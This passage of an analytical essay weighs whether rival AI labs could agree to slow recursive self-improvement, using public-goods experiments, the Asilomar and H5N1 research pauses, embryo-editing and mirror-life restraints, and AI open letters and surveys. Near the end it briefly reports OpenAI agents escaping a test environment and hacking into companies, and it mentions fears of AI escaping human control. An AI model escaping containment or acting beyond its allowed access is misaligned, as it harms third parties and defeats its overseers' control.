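No group escaped disaster when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, but every group had a chance of escape when it was narrowed further to 10. Better measurements of a danger may therefore do little for cooperation until they are quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate threshold may come too late, or reduce the uncertainty by too little. Similarly, years of work on measuring AI risk might not bring rivals closer to an agreement, although it would still help each of them prepare.

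The pledges were least reliable where the uncertainty was greatest. In the version with the widest range, 32 of the 100 players pledged all 20 of their chips, and two gave them. Answers to a questionnaire suggest this was because players who faced a very uncertain threshold used their pledges mainly to get other people to contribute. When the threshold was known or nearly known, players used them mainly to signal what they intended to give. A lab could likewise make a generous promise about a poorly understood danger mainly to get others to contribute.

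The experiments also compared uncertainty about the threshold with uncertainty about the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg took the 150 version and the widest range from their earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which found that cooperation survived when players did not know how large the loss would be. Players still had reason to cooperate because withholding a chip that decided the outcome would save them €1 but bring on a much larger loss, whether it was €10 or €20. If labs behaved the same way, they could disagree about how bad a loss of control over AI would be and still hold back, provided they agreed on where it would start and all thought it bad enough.

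Cooperation can also be stable despite a wide range of possible thresholds if each player has enough to lose. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each player would have to stand to lose at least €95. Even an AI disaster that would kill everyone might not meet this condition, because the condition depends on the company's own loss, which is limited.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold. So warnings about a dangerous level of AI automation could produce some caution even if the exact level is uncertain, though probably less than the danger warrants.

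Unlike AI developers, these players also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier studies modelled uncertainty as a known probability distribution. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when players don't know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

### Pledges, talk and fines

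Pledges work better when everyone knows the target. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students play a version of Milinski's game with a 50 percent chance of loss. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, so every group had €36 in its fund before the players could choose what to pay. In half of the groups, all six players had paid €6 each. In the other half, three "poor" players had paid €12 each and three "rich" ones had paid nothing. Players in some groups could also announce how much they planned to pay, twice during the game.

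| Starting position | Groups reaching the target without pledges | Groups reaching the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Across both starting positions, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of pledges dramatic, but the sample is small, and a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in nine if pledges had no effect. Players mostly kept their word. In the last three rounds, the equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 and paid €30.

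Five equal groups without pledges succeeded, but only one of Milinski's ten groups did at the same level of risk. The forced payments may explain the difference, and an agreement may be easier to complete once some contributions have been made. After the forced payments, a player in an equal group could expect €20 if everyone kept paying €2 a round and €17 if everyone stopped. At the start of Milinski's game, the two amounts were the same.

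In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players paid more from the start. They gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they chose how much to pay, against €2.06 in groups that failed. Over the whole game, rich and poor paid about the same in successful groups, while in failed ones the poor paid €18.17 each and the rich only €12.83. The researchers didn't assign rich players to be generous, so the early payments may partly be a sign that a group was already cooperative, not the cause of its cooperation. Players also disagreed about what was fair, which suggests a real obstacle to agreement. When asked whether the rich should pay more, 90 percent of the poor agreed, but only 62 percent of the rich did. A lab that is behind could similarly see a pause that preserves the leader's advantage as unfair.

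Richer forms of communication can help even when players have no threshold to fear. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups sharing a resource that each member could overuse, as fishing crews can overuse a fishery. In each round, eight players divided tokens between the shared resource and an investment with a fixed return. The resource paid well only when the group used it lightly, but each player was tempted to put in more than was good for the group.

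Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results for players with 25 tokens per round, who had more scope to cheat than those with ten:

| What the players could do | Share of the highest possible earnings |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | −3% |
| Fine each other | 39%, but the cost of fining cancelled the gain |
| Talk face to face before each round | 62% |
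| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining |
| Agree on a plan and on their own fines | 93% |

Players who could talk before every round broke their agreements only 13 percent of the time, although game theory predicts that talk should make no difference because promises in these games aren't binding. After each round they learned the group's total investment but not what each player had invested, so they scolded cheats without knowing who they were. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks alone often got cheats to keep to the agreement again.

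Six groups of experienced players had the chance to write their own rules, and the 93 percent in the last row covers only the four that did. The other two earned 56 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements 42 percent of the time. Groups that could agree on rules may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the rules don't necessarily account for the whole difference.

The evidence that fines increase cooperation is weaker than the evidence that talking does. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish each other did not increase cooperation, with or without communication. Communication alone was significantly more effective. Ostrom reports that some players fined people they suspected of fining them, including people who had behaved well. Rival labs with the power to punish each other might do the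 same.

Talking helped Ostrom's players resist a temptation that pledges could not overcome in Barrett and Dannenberg's wide-range games. The games differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Barrett and Dannenberg's players typed in numbers anonymously and played for real only once. Ostrom's players sat facing each other, talked again after every round and could see from the total whether someone had cheated. The heads of AI companies can also meet repeatedly, but they would not automatically learn that someone had secretly gone back to automating research.

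*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, because cooperative players kept investing after the group had fallen behind. Committed free riders did not change. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may gain more from existing goodwill than from persuading sceptics. This advice is better suited to a common fund, where generous players can make up for a stingy one, than to a danger that a single lab can create.

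### Exercises about AI races

In tabletop exercises, players act out a story with a facilitator's guidance, usually with no money at stake. The best documented one on AI races is Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has developed since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives as AI advances. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years.

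The companies generally raced each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that firms stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players also tried to acquire researchers, computing power and data. When the supply of chips broke down, AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the situation became less stable. Players made international agreements in some games, but these were often fragile.

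The gap between what the firms told governments and what they did is more believable because it resembles the inflated pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But the facilitators' recollections don't establish how often players showed restraint, so they can't be compared with the "8 of 10" figure, and they can't show why the players acted as they did. The designers chose which technologies players could develop and what each would do, so some of the racing may come from the rules. Running half of the games with inspectors and half without, and assigning players at random, would give much better evidence.

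Exercises for officials can leave out the rivals. In the Day After AGI exercises run by the research organisation RAND, participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. They face a crisis caused by advanced AI, discuss options prepared by their staff and recommend a response. RAND's report covers four runs of one scenario. Such exercises can show what officials would want to know before acting, but all the participants represent the same government, so none of them has to decide whether to trust a competitor.

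### From students to labs

The small stakes in the laboratory are less of a problem than they appear. If every sum in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were a billion times larger, the dividing line would still be at 15.8 chips, because it depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of avoiding it. The number of players does not affect the line either, so having only a few frontier labs would not remove the incentive to free-ride. But a student in the laboratory decides alone in a few minutes, while a company has investors, lawyers and months to plan, and may be better at both keeping an agreement and finding ways around it.

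A bigger difference is that AI developers have no agreed range for where AI becomes dangerous, and some doubt that there is a threshold at all. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were all shown the same range, and each knew that the others had seen it too. A player who thinks that 50 chips are enough will not pay towards 150, however much they fear the loss. Real negotiations could therefore go worse than the wide-range games, although labs can talk and react to each other for years, which those players could not.

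Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, fear of crossing it is not enough and countries need penalties. When the threshold's range is widest in their game, a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.20, so a fine of just over €0.80 per missing chip would make withholding unprofitable. Four of Ostrom's six groups agreed to fines of their own, so a government need not impose them. But fining was possible only because the experimenters showed the players what each of them had put in, and a lab's rivals have no comparable record of how it uses AI in its research.

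## When scientists agreed to stop an experiment

Researchers have occasionally agreed to stop using a method before it hurt anyone. The best-known cases come from biology, where an organism that escapes from one laboratory could harm people everywhere. The scientists who stopped were risking their careers, and nobody showed them what their rivals were doing.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. To copy this recombinant DNA, they usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that tumour-virus genes might end up in bacteria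 that grow in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the alarm spread. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, when it issued its first rules on recombinant DNA, so his history is well informed but not neutral. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer reported that he and Stanley Cohen had joined pieces of DNA that made bacteria resistant to two antibiotics. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts, "we'd tell people not to do these experiments".

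In July 1974, eleven scientists asked researchers throughout the world to put off two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). Type 1 gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already have. Type 2 joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside cells. The scientists also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had developed gene cloning.

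The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. This condition was loose, because nobody said how much evaluation would be enough. But the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew when they would decide what to do next.

Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists observed it universally. Berg and Singer both helped to organise the response, and nobody inspected laboratories, so a few breaches could have gone unnoticed. Some scientists did give up work they cared about. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop Type 1 experiments already under way. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson protested that the letter seemed to ban research he had done for years.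 It gave that impression partly because the journal *Nature* had dropped a word when printing it.

### Matching safeguards to risk

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had little new evidence about the danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium, and the biologist Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. The main change was in the safeguards available. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and one group stayed up late designing such a virus.

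The scientists also had a reason to agree quickly. On the third evening, lawyers told them about their legal liability and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including Watson and Cohen.

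The moratorium had lasted seven months. In its place, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk:

| Estimated risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Genes from bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
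| Low | Purified DNA with a known, harmless function | Staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |
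| Too high for existing safeguards | Toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes | None; scientists should put off the experiment |

Using weaker bacteria could justify a less elaborate laboratory, so a scientist could make an experiment acceptable by improving its safeguards. Berg and colleagues called the categories interim and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more. They wanted the strictest protection at the beginning.

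An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the top level, researchers also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals.

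NIH's own laboratories and those it funded had to follow the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. NIH funded most of the research, so it could punish violations by withholding money. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most companies followed the rules voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from licences to a total moratorium, but no federal bill passed.

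### How the rules loosened

By 1978 the original guidelines looked unnecessarily strict. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, scientists had dismissed the fear that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. In December 1978 NIH issued new guidelines that included a procedure for changing them. NIH had to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and then the NIH director decided. NIH also added 14 people to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

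The agency then relaxed the rules in steps. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used. It lowered more requirements that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. Two scientists, including David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

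By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of this work was unregulated. Some of it had become a high-school exercise. This is the clearest case of scientists finding out whether a method was above the bar. They had feared that it was, learned that most of the work was far below, and relaxed the limit accordingly.

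If *n* independent experiments all pass without an accident, one can be 95 percent confident that the chance of an accident in each is below about 3/*n*. After a million safe experiments, that limit would be about 3 in a million, provided someone would have noticed an accident. NIH didn't need to wait for that many, because it also had evidence of why K-12 was unlikely to spread.

AI developers will have far fewer trials of recursive self-improvement. If ten models in a row built their successors without passing on a serious fault, the risk per model could still be as high as 26 percent at the same level of confidence. Even that figure assumes the risk stays the same as the models become more capable. Developers would need to understand why faults do or do not pass from one model to the next, as biologists came to understand K-12.

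Because of the moratorium, the scientists who had raised the alarm faced angry public hearings and threats of legislation. When a television interviewer asked Berg in 1977 about his decision, he said it had been right at the time but he wasn't sure he would make the same choice again, according to the magazine Distillations.

### Making viruses more transmissible

Evidence did much less to settle an argument about bird flu experiments. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (Scientific American, 2012) reports that in December 2011 the US government, advised by its biosecurity board, asked two journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. A month later,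 leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause.

The pause covered only experiments that could make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The researchers paused voluntarily. They already thought their work was worth the risk and wanted time to explain its benefits and precautions to others, whereas Berg's group had stopped work in the 1974 moratorium to find out whether that work was dangerous.

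In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it in January 2013 with a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that the benefits of the research outweighed the risks because a virus that spreads between mammals might emerge naturally. They also considered it sufficient to do the work at an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level.

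In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 with a new review procedure, according to Zimmer and Anthes (2025) in the *New York Times*. By then, researchers had tried to calculate the risk and reached very different answers.

In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory carried roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. They took a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years from accident records and multiplied it by an assumed 5 to 60 percent chance that a worker infected with such a virus would start a widespread outbreak. Fouchier allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory and expected an accident of this kind less than once in 33 billion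 years. The epidemiologists' lowest estimate is more than three million times higher.

Nobody could tell from accident records at ordinary laboratories whether Fouchier's precautions worked as well as he thought, and nobody could wait for a pandemic to find out. The two sides also disagreed about how much the research would help against natural outbreaks. Covid-19 made both questions more important but didn't resolve them, because people still disagree about whether that virus came from a laboratory.

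US policy on risky pathogen research kept changing. In 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more studies, although the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal (Science, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter restrictions. NIH paused flagged projects, but by September the government had missed its deadline for a permanent policy (Reason, 2025).

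That policy came in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven outcomes. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists the outcomes, which include making a microbe more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. Researchers and their institutions must attest that their work falls outside the ban, and a single federal board will review doubtful cases. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until the agency published detailed instructions, which were due in November.

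ASPR's public summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks that in practice it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A Chinese account, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

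The wording explains much of the difficulty. A biologist in 1974 could tell before starting whether an experiment would put a new toxin gene into a bacterium, but a virologist in 2026 has to predict whether an experiment could seriously harm society. Experts' estimates of that risk have differed by a factor of millions. A rule against AI research that "could lead to loss of control" would have the same weakness.

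### Editing human embryos

Scientists discouraged heritable genome editing long before they had a good way to do it. Editing an embryo changes DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists thought nobody should consider such editing without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety.

CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, made the question urgent. In 2015 two groups of scientists published warnings, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, and Berg and Baltimore signed the one in *Science*. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. *Trust in Science* compares this sequence with the 1970s, when private discussions also led to a published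 letter and then a conference.

This time the restraint failed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not warned the public. After the births, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, which may deter others.

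CRISPR had enabled many laboratories to edit embryos, which made a breach more likely, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. If 100 laboratories could edit embryos and each had an independent 1 percent chance of trying to produce a baby from an edited embryo, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would try.

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Berg and 16 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a formal moratorium. They wanted countries to promise not to allow any births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow such births if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established broad agreement at home. The moratorium would not have covered laboratory research on embryos or treatments that make changes patients cannot pass on to their children.

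Governments did not adopt this plan, though many already had national bans. A third international summit in 2023 still found heritable editing unacceptable, and in 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But commercial pressure was growing, and that year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing.

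### Mirror life

The most recent attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria could not attack it.

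In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to create one, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

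The warning has had some effect. In 2025 scientists and funders met in Paris to discuss where to draw the line, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (July 2026) bars US federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law banning such research, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should.

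The condition for lifting this restriction is much harder to meet than the one in 1974. Biologists could start with weak strains of *E. coli* and relax the rules as they gained experience. The *Science* group opposed creating even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, so the evidence of safety would have to come from theory and from work on separate molecules. This caution disrupts little work now because few people have invested in mirror life. An equivalent rule for recursive self-improvement would have been least disruptive before labs began using AI for most of their programming.

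### Choosing which cases to count

These cases are famous partly because scientists did agree to stop. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, noted that suspensions of biomedical research were "almost unheard of" and could name only one earlier example in the United States. A list of moratoria leaves out the warnings that did not stop research.

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret from Nazi Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. Szilard wanted secrecy, not an end to the experiments, but his appeal failed under the kind of rivalry that AI developers face.

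Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, described a different bias in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argued that people underestimate how often societies have left technologies undeveloped, because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", meaning valuable technologies that people have held back from. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) mentions human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against group A streptococcus. US regulators kept those vaccines out of human trials for decades, although the infection killed about half a million people a year.

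Such examples disprove the claim that people always build whatever is useful, but they don't show how often warnings work. People may avoid a technology because it is expensive, unpopular or ineffective, and Grace wonders whether some banned weapons are just not very useful. The vaccine example also shows that restraint can lead to deaths. To estimate how often warnings work, someone would have to list, without knowing the outcomes, every method that a substantial group of experts called too dangerous, and then count the methods that people stopped using.

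### How AI differs

Even a high success rate in biology might not carry over to AI, because the conditions are different:

| Method | Who paid for the work | Commercial value at the time | What was off limits | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly governments | None yet | Two types of experiment | None |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Mostly governments | Little | Making one virus more transmissible | None |
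| Heritable editing, since 2015 | Governments and private investors | Potentially large | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Births announced in 2018 |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Governments and charities | None yet | Creating a mirror organism | None, but nobody can make one yet |
| Recursive self-improvement | Companies | Very large | Nothing agreed | Not applicable |

Public funding gave governments an easy way to enforce their rules. Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot stop them by withholding grants. Virology has a similar problem, because the 2026 policy covers only federally supported research and agencies are still exploring how to deal with the rest, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Most companies followed the 1976 guidelines without being paid to,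 but Congress was considering bills that would have bound them, and few had products to lose. The Asilomar scientists wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet.

Biologists were competitive too. In 1971 a young NIH scientist, Andrew Lewis, had not shared some hybrid viruses, and Watson was so annoyed that he listed ways to force Lewis to share them. But biologists competed mainly for credit, which they could get only by publishing. Anyone who secretly did a Type 1 experiment in 1974 could not have claimed the discovery without revealing the breach. An AI lab that secretly automates its research gets a better model, which it can sell without explaining how the model was made.

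An agreement on AI would still have the advantage of involving only a small number of frontier labs. Far more people were able to do heritable editing, and it took only one of them to break the agreement. The advantage will shrink if the method spreads to smaller developers.

Much also depends on which AI method developers want to stop. In 1974, biologists gave up two types of experiment and continued the rest of their work. Training models without showing their chain of thought to the grader would be a similarly narrow sacrifice. Giving up automated research would change the daily work of almost every engineer at a frontier lab, and no group of biologists has agreed to anything so broad.

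## What open letters and surveys show about agreement

The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had eleven signatures and named two types of experiment to put off. Some letters about AI have had tens of thousands of signatures, but the best-known early ones were about models rather than methods of building them. In 2026, campaigners and lab employees turned their attention to recursive self-improvement.

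### From bigger models to self-improvement

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

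It was hard to tell which models the letter covered, because "more powerful" has no standard unit of measurement. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Better training can make a small model outperform a bigger one, so size is not the same as power. The institute also warned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

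The labs did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Its supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). This time the proposed ban had no fixed length and would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. The statement did not specify who would measure the support or the consensus. It also left open whether a lab that automates its research is already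 developing superintelligence.

Scientists had proposed a limit on self-improvement before then. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which held that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, gives a similar rule as one example of a prohibition governments could adopt. Its organisers wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026 but did not endorse any particular red line. As worded, the Call's example would allow a lab to automate nearly all of its research as long as a person approved each round.

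Three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, went further in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set and judge their own limits, and the groups want governments to turn these into one common threshold that independent experts verify. Developers would also have to show an independent authority that their most capable systems are safe, including those that only their staff use. This is much closer to a limit on a method, although the groups did not propose a number.

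Other organisations still want to stop the models themselves. Five days later, a coalition working on digital rights, labour and other causes called for a moratorium on all frontier AI, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The coalition is concerned about fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs, as well as loss of control. Existing models can cause the first three, so stopping recursive self-improvement would not address all of its concerns. One of its five conditions for lifting the moratorium includes a ban on self-improvement that could escape containment.

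| Statement | What developers would stop | Until when | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 signatures |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Whatever governments agree to prohibit | Not specified | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | 134,015 signatures |
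| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | 1,386 lab employees |
| *Statement on RSI 2026*, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement beyond a common threshold | It can be done safely | 22 organisations and nine individuals within four days |
| Civil-society moratorium call, September 2026 | Developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Five conditions are met | More than 60 organisations and experts |

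These totals cannot be added because the same people often signed more than one statement. The change of subject is clearest at the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 it wanted to stop models above a certain power. In September 2026 its policy director called for immediate limits on a method, in a statement titled *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026).

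None of these statements mentions training on written reasoning. The best evidence of a shared judgement about that method is still the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which made a mild request of developers.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) matters most for an agreement between labs because its signers build the models. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several founders of Anthropic and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

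The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time". They did not ask for a halt, and a person could sign and still think that nobody should use the option this year, or ever.

The signers' personal comments show that the letter left room for different views on coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, referred more cautiously to a "possible need" for coordination, but wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort would work only if it were international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

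By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, and nearly a quarter of them (267) had withheld their names from the public list, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared their employers, and others may only have wanted to avoid publicity.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may have persuaded some people to sign. But the signatures do not show how many employees read the statement and declined to sign, so they cannot show what most employees think.

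### What researchers say when asked

Surveys are better suited to finding out what share of a group agrees. One question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), asked how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

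The answers depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a version of the same question before the event started. The 2023 question was also about AI advances in general, so a researcher who answered "5 percent" might want to stop one method, all of them or none.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

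Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the researchers were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, a result of 20 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 59 to 93 percent. The result is therefore weak support for the claim by Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, that "most experts" expect self-improving AI to escape human control. He made the claim in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

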